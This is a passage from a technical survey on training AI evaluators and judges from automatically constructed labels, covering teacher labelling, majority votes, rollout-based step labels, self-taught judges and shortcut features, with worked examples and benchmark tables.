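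The student also gave a high score to "I don't know" in a conversation about a bus pass, though human annotators considered the reply inappropriate. This is probably because, of the three classes, "relevant" is the closest to a reply that suits almost any conversation and adds nothing to it. More data labelled by the same teacher is unlikely to change that.

Two years later, large language models could label training data without special training for the task. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five summarisation models of different sizes and used them to summarise news articles. They then used FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to label each summary by whether the article supported everything in it. FLAN-PaLM rejected 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest one's. This produced about 1.4 million labelled summaries, in which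 any errors came from the summarisation models and were not inserted deliberately.

An 11-billion-parameter student trained on these summaries and an existing human-written dataset reached a ROC-AUC of 87.8, compared with 82.7 for a student trained on the existing dataset alone and 84.9 for the teacher. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that a model scores a supported summary higher than an unsupported one. A student can outperform its teacher because it does only one task and is trained on a great many examples of it.

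Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the better labels or the more realistic summaries were responsible, using 100,000 examples for each student:

| Summaries | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, with inserted errors | By construction | 80.8 |
| Human-written, with inserted errors | From the teacher | 85.3 |
| Written by models | From the teacher, with extra errors added | 85.5 |
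| Written by models | From the teacher | 86.4 |

In the third row, they flipped enough labels to match the estimated accuracy of the labels assigned by construction. Either improvement alone produced most of the gain.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold makes the labels more accurate and the dataset smaller and easier. For example, if a teacher labels 10,000 pairs and its confidence clears the threshold on 6,000 of them, only those 6,000 stay in the dataset.

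| Pairs | Number | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 6,000 | 5,520 | 480 | 8% |
| Below the threshold | 4,000 | 2,600 | 1,400 | 35% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,120 | 1,880 | 18.8% |

Dropping the uncertain pairs cuts the label noise from 18.8% to 8%. It also discards 2,600 correct labels on the hard cases, from which an evaluator has the most to learn.

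Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the errors fall. If they fall at random, n pairs with a share f of wrong labels carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2f)² clean pairs:

```
Above the threshold:   6,000 × 0.84²  = 4,234
Below the threshold:   4,000 × 0.30²  =   360
All, pooled:          10,000 × 0.624² = 3,894
```

On these numbers, the filtered set is slightly better than the full one because the noise in the uncertain pairs outweighs their benefit. But this calculation treats all pairs as equally useful. If the 4,000 uncertain pairs are the only ones that resemble the close calls the evaluator will face, removing them may hurt the evaluator more than this calculation accounts for.

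In the 480 errors above the threshold, the teacher was confident but wrong. These errors are likely to share causes, such as a tendency to overrate generic replies, and if so, they won't average out. Raising the threshold may not help, since the teacher can be as confident about these errors as about its correct labels.

Gekhman and colleagues tried filtering FLAN-PaLM's labels and found no benefit. Specialists had checked 100 of the labels and found errors in 10 of the 50 "supported" labels but only 1 of the 50 "unsupported" ones. The researchers therefore ran the model a second time on the summaries it had labelled "supported" and dropped those it no longer labelled with confidence, which made up 15% of the dataset. Label accuracy rose by about 5%, yet a student model trained on the filtered data scored 86.0, against 86.4 without the filter. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the labels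 were already good and that the student is robust to some noise. Another possible explanation is that the filter also removed useful hard examples.

### Majority votes over answers

For questions with a definite answer, agreement among repeated attempts can replace the teacher. A model answers the same question several times, and the pipeline treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose eight attempts at the train prompt give 16:15 five times, 16:05 twice and 15:15 once. The pipeline labels the five solutions that end in 16:15 "correct" and the other three "incorrect", without using a stored answer.

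Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do. Suppose attempts are independent and all wrong attempts give the same answer. The majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 0.6 probability of being right, but only 27% of the time if that probability is 0.4. In practice, wrong answers are often scattered, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but it still loses to a mistake that most attempts share.

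In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report figures that show how far such labels can be trusted, although they used the vote to choose answers, not to label data. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Problems | Majority answer correct | At least one of eight correct |
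|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 44.4% | 59.6% |

On the school problems, majority labels would be nearly as good as stored answers. On the olympiad problems, the majority was wrong more than half the time. On about 15% of the olympiad problems, at least one attempt found the right answer but was outvoted, so a majority label would have marked a correct solution as incorrect. If the model trains on such labels over many rounds, its common mistakes can replace its rarer correct answers.

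### Rollouts label the steps of a solution

A stored answer or a majority vote gives one label to a whole solution. A process reward model is an evaluator that scores each step of a solution, so it needs a label for each step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, derive step labels from the final answer. The pipeline cuts a solution off after the step in question and has a model, which they call the completer, continue from there N times. It then compares the final answers of these continuations, or rollouts, with the stored answer. There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

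```
soft label = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / N
hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, otherwise 0
```

They used a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 to label the steps of about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions, then trained on the hard labels.

One solution to the train prompt begins "95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes." The completer continues it eight times. Five continuations use this conversion and end at 16:05, while three redo it, get 35 minutes and end at 16:15. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1, so a false statement enters the training data as a good step. If the evaluator had given the step a 20% chance of being correct, its loss would be −ln 0.2 = 1.61 with the hard label, compared with 0.22 with the correct label of 0, so training on the hard label raises the false statement's score.

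Conversely, a correct step can get a 0, as when a solution starts with the correct conversion but the completer gets the addition wrong in all eight continuations.

With more rollouts, fewer correct steps are labelled bad, but more wrong steps are labelled good. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for 4 rollouts, 83% for 8 and 97% for 16. A correct but difficult step from which only 10% of continuations succeed is labelled good 34% of the time with 4 rollouts and 57% with 8. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts. Accuracy fell as they added more, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled good.

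The resulting evaluator was still useful. When it chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model, its choice was correct for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of a set of 500 MATH problems. A majority vote over the same solutions was correct for 88.2% and 45.4%.

### What rollout labels measure

Those results measure how well an evaluator finds solutions with correct answers, which is easier than finding the step where a solution goes wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that rollout labels are poorly suited to finding that step. A rollout label estimates the chance that a particular model will finish successfully from a given step. This chance depends on the model's skill and on how often it notices earlier mistakes, whereas the step is correct or incorrect regardless of which model continues from it.

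Researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources: rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter judge that checked each step, and people. The rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels covered about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, an existing dataset.

They tested the evaluators on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first faulty step, if there was one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy at naming the first faulty step in faulty solutions and its accuracy at finding no fault in sound ones. The last column gives the average accuracy over seven mathematics tests when the evaluator picked one of eight solutions.

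| Source of step labels | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Mean F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels gave the best results on school problems and by far the worst on the two olympiad-level sets. The evaluator trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of correct OlympiadBench solutions as error-free, compared with 97% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had been labeled as errors because the completer couldn't finish the solution from them. The comparison with human labels is less direct because those labels come from PRM800K, which contains different solutions.

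The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three evaluators. Rollout labels also have an advantage on that test, because picking a solution with the right answer is close to what they predict.

The difference between the two abilities is clearer on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the faulty step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on human labels. Evaluators trained on rollouts also chose solutions best when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used only the last step's score, which would be expected if every score forecasts the final answer. The other evaluators did better with the lowest score or the product of all scores.

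A rule that required more rollouts to succeed would have caught the error in the train example, where only three of eight recovered. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose, presumably because a strict rule rejects more correct steps than wrong ones. They recommend accepting a step if a single rollout succeeds, which would still label the false conversion as good.

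### Removing noise from rollout labels

Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and an evaluator trained on them did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Filtering helped here but not in TrueTeacher, probably because rollout labels start out much noisier. After filtering, hard labels also did clearly better than soft ones. A soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect step, an effect that other noise had hidden before filtering.

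This remedy needs a judge that can check the steps. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, try to clean the labels using only the completer. They first measure the completer's "self-confidence" on a question, which is the share of its own full attempts that reach the right answer. On low-confidence questions, rollouts tended to place the first error too early, because the completer failed to reach the right answer even from correct steps. On high-confidence questions, rollouts from a strong completer tended to place the error too late, because the completer recovered from wrong steps.

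SCAN therefore keeps only questions with high self-confidence. It accepts solutions with correct answers to these questions as error-free and spends rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, which reduces the computing cost to 6% of the usual procedure. It then softens the labels just before the first step from which every rollout fails:

```
label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)
```

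Suppose that in the train example all eight rollouts from the next step, "So the train arrives at 16:05", fail. The false conversion is one step earlier, within the two steps that SCAN treats as uncertain. If the completer solves the whole problem 75% of the time, the false conversion's label becomes 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 instead of 1. A weaker completer that recovers in two of eight rollouts and solves the problem 50% of the time would also produce 0.5. SCAN divides by the completer's solve rate to make labels from different completers comparable.

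*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stops counting recoveries as successes. A 7-billion-parameter judge model checks whether a later step in each successful rollout revised the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure. In the train example, all three recoveries would count as failures, and the false conversion would correctly get a 0.

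Xie and colleagues also checked the original labels against human labels on PRM800K. Across seven completers, hard labels from rollouts were right only 61% to 67% of the time, far below the 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found on easier problems. A completer with 32 billion parameters did no better than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, so using a larger completer does not solve the problem. The judge raised accuracy to between 67% and 69%.

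In one example, a solution to a problem about the prime factors of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. An evaluator trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6. A further stage uses a form of self-training, repeatedly replacing labels that differ sharply from the evaluator's predictions with those predictions.

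The evaluators in the next table all started from Qwen mathematics models with 7 billion parameters.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Mean F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| Rollouts without recoveries (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| The same, then relabelled by the evaluator (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| SCAN, one completer (Ding and colleagues) | 101,000 | 56.8 |
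| SCAN, three completers (Ding and colleagues) | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| Rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter judge in agreement (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

Ding and colleagues describe their result as an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the 19.9 comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that they prompted as a judge without further training. Most of the gain may therefore come from training on step labels of any kind. SCAN's 59.1 also exceeds the 56.5 for human labels, but only because of the easier problems. It led by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, was level on Omni-MATH, and trailed by 4.8 on OlympiadBench. This pattern is to be expected, since SCAN discards questions the completer usually gets wrong.

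The evaluator in the last row had ten times as much data as most of the others, and help from a much larger model. It outscored that model, which got 61.2 on the same test.

Choosing better among the existing labels is sometimes enough. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, worked with 565,096 solutions to problems that include images. A step was labelled good if at least one of its 16 rollouts succeeded, so only 3.57% of steps counted as errors. The researchers found that steps labelled good after very few successes acted like steps with flipped labels. They ranked solutions by how evenly good and bad steps are mixed and how often rollouts from the good steps succeed. Training on the top 10% matched training on everything. This ranking favours solutions that contain errors, as long as the good steps around them are reliable, whereas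 some filters remove every difficult case.

All these methods for labelling steps rely on a stored final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) avoids this by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step. The resulting evaluator was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors than the same model used as a judge.

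## How a judge is trained on constructed pairs

A preference pair and its label are enough to train a reward model, but a judge must also learn to write reasoning, which preference datasets rarely contain. Experts could write this reasoning, but paying them would bring back the expense that constructed pairs avoid. A stronger judge could also supply it, if one exists. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Wang and colleagues at Meta published in August 2024, needs neither experts nor a stronger judge because it trains mostly on judgements it generated itself.

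### The Self-Taught Evaluator, step by step

The seed model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters. A second model, Mixtral, did much of the preparation.

1. **Select prompts.** Mixtral sorted real users' requests from a collection called WildChat into categories. Wang and colleagues kept the 20,582 it classed as reasoning, because they expected these to be hard.
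2. **Write the chosen response.** Mixtral answers the prompt in the usual way.
3. **Write the rejected response.** Mixtral changes the instruction into a closely related one with a different meaning, and answers the changed version as well as it can.
4. **Sample judgements.** The current judge sees the original prompt with both responses in random order, and writes 15 separate judgements.
5. **Filter.** The pipeline throws out every judgement whose verdict contradicts the constructed label and picks one of the rest at random. If none is left, the pair drops out.
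6. **Fine-tune.** The seed model trains on the surviving judgements, with equal numbers of "A" and "B" verdicts.
7. **Repeat from step 4** with the new judge. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the seed model, not from the previous round's weights.

In the train example, suppose the judge adds up the times correctly and chooses "At 16:15" in 11 of its 15 judgements, and chooses the rejected "At 16:05" in the other four. One of the 11 correct judgements, including its arithmetic, becomes a training text.

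The judge therefore learns from its own reasoning but not from its own labels. If all 15 judgements favoured the wrong answer, "At 16:05", the pair would drop out of the training data, whereas a judge that labelled its own pairs would train on the mistake. The name "self-taught" is slightly inaccurate, because Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round and Llama took over from the second. A first-round judge scored 81.4 on RewardBench when Llama wrote both the responses and the judgements, and 83.9 when Mixtral wrote both.

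The advantage of using a response to a changed instruction as a negative is that it can be fluent, confident and correct for that instruction, so the judge has to compare it with the original prompt to find the fault. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad response to the original instruction. After one round, the judge trained on those responses scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained on responses to changed instructions.

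### Five rounds of training

The table shows the judge's results over five rounds. MT-Bench contains human choices between chatbot answers, and the figures exclude ties. HelpSteer2 contains responses that annotators rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response with the higher total rating counts as better.

| Judge | RewardBench | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, right in both orders |
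|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 61.1 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 60.6 |

Scores rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench and 5.5 on HelpSteer2. Agreement on MT-Bench rose by about one point in the first round, then fluctuated, falling below the seed model's level in round 4. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgements raised scores slightly on both RewardBench and MT-Bench, to 88.7 and 79.5.

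The judge also still favored whichever response came second, even though its training had balanced the two positions. On RewardBench, it was right 91.1% of the time when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first.

To compare constructed pairs with human labels, Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2. The judge trained on human labels scored higher after one round (85.6 against 83.9) but slightly lower after four (87.0 against 87.7). Nvidia's reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 from a Llama-3 model of the same size, scored 88.8, so the small lead for constructed pairs holds among judges trained this way but does not extend to evaluators in general. Mixing the two sources after one round gave at best 85.8, barely more than human labels alone.

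### Why human agreement barely moved

Almost all of the RewardBench gain came from two of its four sections. Chat Hard rose from 58.9 to 84.2 and Safety from 69.2 to 91.5. Reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although every training prompt came from the reasoning category. Chat fell from 97.6 to 96.6.

The judge may have had an advantage on Chat Hard, because about half of the bad answers there were produced the same way as its training negatives. A comparison with human labels gives some support for this. The final judge trained on constructed pairs scored seven points higher on Chat Hard than the one trained on HelpSteer2, but four points lower on Reasoning.

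But familiarity with the recipe can't fully explain the gains on Chat Hard. The judge trained on HelpSteer2 had no changed-instruction negatives in its training data, and its score still rose to 77.2. And when Wang and colleagues applied their recipe to coding prompts instead of reasoning prompts, the Chat Hard score fell slightly, to 55.9. If the recipe alone were enough to raise the score, coding prompts should have raised it too.

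The Safety results suggest a different explanation. A judge trained only on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems improved from 69.2 to 79.4 on Safety, even though those problems contain nothing about dangerous requests. The seed model probably had enough knowledge to judge the Safety pairs but was bad at judging, so almost any practice helped. It had much less to gain from practice on MT-Bench, where it started at 77.8. GPT-4, which was then a much stronger judge, scored 79.1.

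HelpSteer2 shows that agreement with human ratings can improve. Its annotators scored correctness and helpfulness separately, which probably ties the labels more closely to whether a response does what the prompt asks. A judge also learns to assess this from changed-instruction pairs. On MT-Bench, both answers often address the question, and people choose between them for reasons the training did not cover. This explanation fits the figures best, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

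*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the Self-Taught Evaluator on two benchmarks that appeared after it. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors in content and ignores differences in style, the evaluator scored 73.6, compared with 64.9 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without judge training. On JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers from strong models to difficult questions, the evaluator scored 48.3 and Llama scored 50.3. JudgeBench counts a pair only if the judge picks the right answer whichever one comes first, so guessing gives about 25. Training on answers to the wrong question had not made the judge better at finding a flaw in a hard argument.

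### What passes the filter and what drops out

The filter checks only the verdict. Researchers had used similar filters to train models on mathematics, where a faulty derivation rarely ends at the right number. A judge's verdict has only two possible values, so a judgement without sound reasoning is still right about half the time. Suppose that 40 of every 100 judgements reason soundly and reach the right verdict, while the other 60 are effectively guesses, 30 of which match the label. The filter keeps 70 judgements, and 43% of them contain reasoning that the judge should not learn.

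Sampling 15 judgements makes the filter more lenient still. If each one matches the label with probability p, then

```
chance that the pair survives = 1 − (1 − p)^15

p = 0.50   →   99.997%
p = 0.10   →   79%
p = 0.02   →   26%
```

This matters most when the label is wrong. If the "rejected" response is actually better, and the judge picks it nine times in ten, the pair still enters the training set 79% of the time, along with a text that argues for the worse response.

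Wang and colleagues print a training example in which something close to this happens. A user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses do the same calculation and get 35%. The only substantial difference is that the rejected one calls the result a percentage increase, presumably because the changed instruction asked for that. The judgement gives both responses full marks for accuracy, then picks the labelled winner on the grounds that "percentage difference" is the more specific term. Neither response is better, so training on this text teaches the judge to invent a difference in quality.

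Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges are right for reasons that people would not give. They took 1,000 comparisons that human experts had explained and had GPT-5 split each explanation into points. They kept only cases with three to seven points. A judge gave its own five main reasons, and another model matched these one to one with the human points. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

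Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini identified nearly 50% fewer of the reasons humans gave. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models correctly preferred response B, but o3 identified that response A exceeded the limit, while o3-mini credited B for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

The measure gives a judge no credit for a valid reason that the annotator left out, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of the reasoning is bad. The training results are more informative. The judge's overlap with human reasons declined when the reward depended only on the verdict. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the overlap from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on JudgeBench was seven points higher than with verdicts alone. This method requires human explanations, which constructed pairs do not have.

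A pair drops out of training if all 15 judgements contradict its label. Either the label is false or the judge is consistently wrong, and the filter can't distinguish these cases. Removing false labels is useful, but if the judge is wrong, removing the pair means that training never corrects the mistake directly, and it can disappear only if training on other pairs happens to help. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, which would bring back some of the lost pairs, but a mistake that training on easier pairs doesn't correct can last through every round.

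There is evidence that dropping the hardest pairs often works better. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of synthetic test conversations, ranks its pairs by difficulty, based on how many judges get them wrong and how strong those judges are. Its developers checked 120 pairs by hand and found that most of the mislabelled and ambiguous ones were among the hardest. When they fine-tuned judges on pairs from different difficulty levels, the judge trained on the easiest level scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest.

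### Learning from wrong judgements

The Self-Taught Evaluator discards its wrong judgements. Saha and colleagues, also at Meta, use them in a successor called EvalPlanner. For each judgement, the judge first writes a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, without seeing the responses. It then carries out the plan on the two responses and gives a verdict.

EvalPlanner takes most of its training data from the changed-instruction pairs of Wang and colleagues. It adds about 4,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems with known answers. For each pair, the judge writes five plans and carries out each plan eight times, four times with the responses in each order. The judge then trains on the resulting judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of those with the right verdict relative to those with the wrong one.

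EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, starting from a seed at 84.0. An experiment with 2,500 mathematics prompts shows which ingredient mattered:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Verdicts without reasoning | 86.2 |
| Right judgements only | 86.8 |
| Right judgements, then right against wrong | 90.5 |

Training the judge to write out its reasoning as well as its verdict added only 0.6 points over training on verdicts alone. Training it to contrast correct judgements with wrong ones added another 3.7. Fresh judgements helped more than extra pairs. After one round of DPO, the judge scored 92.3 with 5,000 pairs and 92.5 with 22,000. A second round, on new pairs with judgements from the improved judge, raised the score to 93.9.

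*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on about 22,000 of the same kinds of constructed pairs. For each pair, the judge writes five judgements and earns a reward of 1 for each right verdict. The training algorithm then makes the judgements that scored above the group's average more likely. The judge thus learns from its own current judgements rather than by imitating a fixed set of texts. But if all five verdicts are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the judge learns nothing from that group. EvalPlanner also leaves out pairs without a single right verdict, so both methods, like the Self-Taught Evaluator, learn nothing from pairs where every sampled verdict is wrong.

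The next table compares the judges with the models they started from. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. One contains 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, and the other contains pairs in which one response is known to be correct.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | PPE, correct answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
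| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 85.4 | 48.6 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 69.5 | 32.3 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| J1, 8B | 85.7 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 60.3 |

The gap seen with the Self-Taught Evaluator appears again with J1, in a cleaner comparison. The larger J1 gained 7.2 points at recognising correct answers but only 0.4 at predicting human votes, and the latter gain is within the sampling error. The smaller J1 gained 3.9 points on human votes, from a much lower start. None of the evaluators that Whitehouse and colleagues list scored above 68.3 on the votes, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and a reward model trained on 237,000 pairs. Part of the explanation is therefore that visitors disagree with one another, which limits how well any evaluator can predict their votes, and a 70-billion-parameter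 model is already close to the best score achieved. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report, so the RewardBench scores are somewhat inflated and the other results are better evidence.

Unlike the Self-Taught Evaluator, J1 improved its score on JudgeBench. The mathematics pairs are a likely reason, since their rejected responses contain mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. EvalPlanner also trained on such pairs and gained eight points from the same seed model, but it gained only 0.6 from the older Llama-3.1 seed, so the data alone does not guarantee improvement.

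The larger J1 was still sensitive to response order, changing its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the responses were swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the 8-billion-parameter judge only when it was right in both orders, which cut reversals on the PPE correctness pairs from 36.8% to 28.7%. A more thorough fix was to have the judge score each response alone, from 0 to 10, and reward it when the response labeled better got the higher score. That judge gave tied scores to 9.4% of the pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, whereas the ordinary J1 was right in both orders on 39.1%.

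### Judging answers about images

For all three of these judges, other models wrote at least some of the responses. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a single 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, for every step. For captions and long answers, the model describes an image and then changes details in the description, such as colours or numbers. For questions with short answers, the model makes 16 attempts. The majority answer becomes the chosen response, and a different answer becomes the rejected one.

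The filter is stricter than in the Self-Taught Evaluator, because the judge must pick the better response in both orders. A guess passes a quarter of the time instead of half. In the earlier example with 40 sound judgements and 60 guesses, 15 guesses would pass, and the unsound share would fall from 43% to 27%. The judge kept 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round, so the training set grew as Wang and colleagues predicted.

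Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on the VL-RewardBench benchmark, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%) and below GPT-4o (62.4%). On Multimodal RewardBench, it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. These figures are low for a choice between two responses, and Lin and colleagues used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on safety hardly changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, which they attribute to the lack of deliberately toxic or biased responses in the training data.

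Lin and colleagues also found that training on majority answers gave a better judge than training on the stored correct answers, partly because more of the majority pairs passed the filter. When they cut the majority set to the same size, its advantage shrank but remained. They suspect that a correct label does little to ensure sound reasoning. In one example, the judge picked the right response for its style and missed a transcription error in the other.

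### FARE and the return of human labels

FARE, a family of evaluators that Xu and colleagues released in October 2025, uses a similar filter but has 2.5 million training examples, about a hundred times as many as J1.

About 1.4 million of FARE's examples come from existing datasets, with labels from human annotators and leading language models. The rest get their labels from stored answers or inserted errors. Because FARE is trained partly on human preferences, its results can't show how well a judge would perform if trained on constructed pairs alone. Like the Self-Taught Evaluator, FARE learns from reasoning written by the judge itself. The current judge writes four judgements per example, and FARE trains on one that matches the label or drops the example if none does. Unlike the Self-Taught Evaluator, FARE continues training from its latest weights, and it trains on the easier examples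 in each batch first.

The 20-billion-parameter version of FARE scored 64.3 on JudgeBench, above the 60.0 of J1, which is more than three times its size. But its base model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, already scored 59.4 without judge training, so most of the apparent progress from J1 to FARE on this benchmark came with the better base model. Judge training added 4.9 points on JudgeBench and only 0.6 on RM-Bench. It raised scores much more on two specialised tasks, from 73.9 to 84.4 at locating faulty steps in mathematics and from 61.3 to 76.7 at judging the use of software tools.

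Xu and colleagues also used the evaluator to check another model's answers during reinforcement learning. That model performed 14.1% better, in relative terms, than one trained with a program that checked answers by matching text.

### Trained judges in 2026

By 2026, specialised judges had to compete with general-purpose models that judged well without special training. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 84.9 on JudgeBench, 20 points above FARE. The judge that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on human verdicts and reasons reached 82.0 in February 2026, 2.9 points below GPT-5's score.

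Reinforcement learning on verdicts, as in J1, had become the dominant method by September, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). This method shares a problem with the earlier filter. The paper points out that it gives every word of a judgement the same credit and provides no direct guidance on which criteria to choose or how to weigh them.

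Some developers now construct new pairs in every round to keep pace with the model the judge evaluates. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model sets tasks, another solves them, and a judge trains partly on pairs that rank the solver's response above the task-setter's. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with that ranking more than 60% of the time in every round. *J-Zero* treats the labels as reliable because of this agreement, but if Claude's verdicts were right, up to 40% of the labels could have been false.

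The clearest successes are small judges with narrow tasks. In October 2026, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* reported results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained separately on each of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. One model rewrites each labeled response so that its label should flip. A second model then compares the two versions in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if this model confirms the flip. The Self-Taught Evaluator uses the judge in training for this check, but the researchers chose an outside model because earlier work had found independent checkers more reliable.

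| Judge | Average F1 over six criteria |
|---|---|
| 8B model, untrained | 74.5 |
| Trained on constructed pairs only | 75.9 |
| Trained on labelled single responses only | 87.9 |
| Trained on both | 90.4 |
| GPT 5.6, untrained | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained | 78.6 |

The small judge beat Gemini partly because it had trained on examples from the same datasets as the test, with the same labelling conventions, while the larger models had only a prompt. Most of its improvement came from the labelled single responses. Adding the constructed pairs to those labels gave another 2.5 points. Training on the pairs alone gave almost no improvement, but that judge had never been trained to assess single responses, which the test required.

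## How evaluators learn traces of the generation process

A label by construction records which process made a response. The developer wants the evaluator to learn quality from these labels, but the pairwise loss falls whenever the evaluator scores the chosen response higher, whatever the reason. Suppose a large model writes the chosen answers to questions like the train prompt and a small model writes the rejected ones. If the large model usually puts the arrival time in bold and the small one seldom does, an evaluator can predict most of the labels from the bold type, without adding 95 minutes to 14:40 to check the answer. The bold type is a generation artefact, and an evaluator that prefers it has learned a shortcut.

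Evaluators trained on human labels also learn shortcuts, because people often choose longer or more agreeable answers, but these shortcuts are limited to features that sway a reader. When labels are constructed, an evaluator can use any difference between the processes that generated the chosen and rejected responses, including differences no reader would notice. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same pipeline doesn't expose the problem, because the same traces predict the labels there. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy drops on data where shortcut features no longer correlate with the chosen response.

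### How much a single feature gives away

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well one feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. Let p be the share of chosen responses that have the feature, and q the share of rejected responses that have it. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the response that has it, and guesses if both or neither do.

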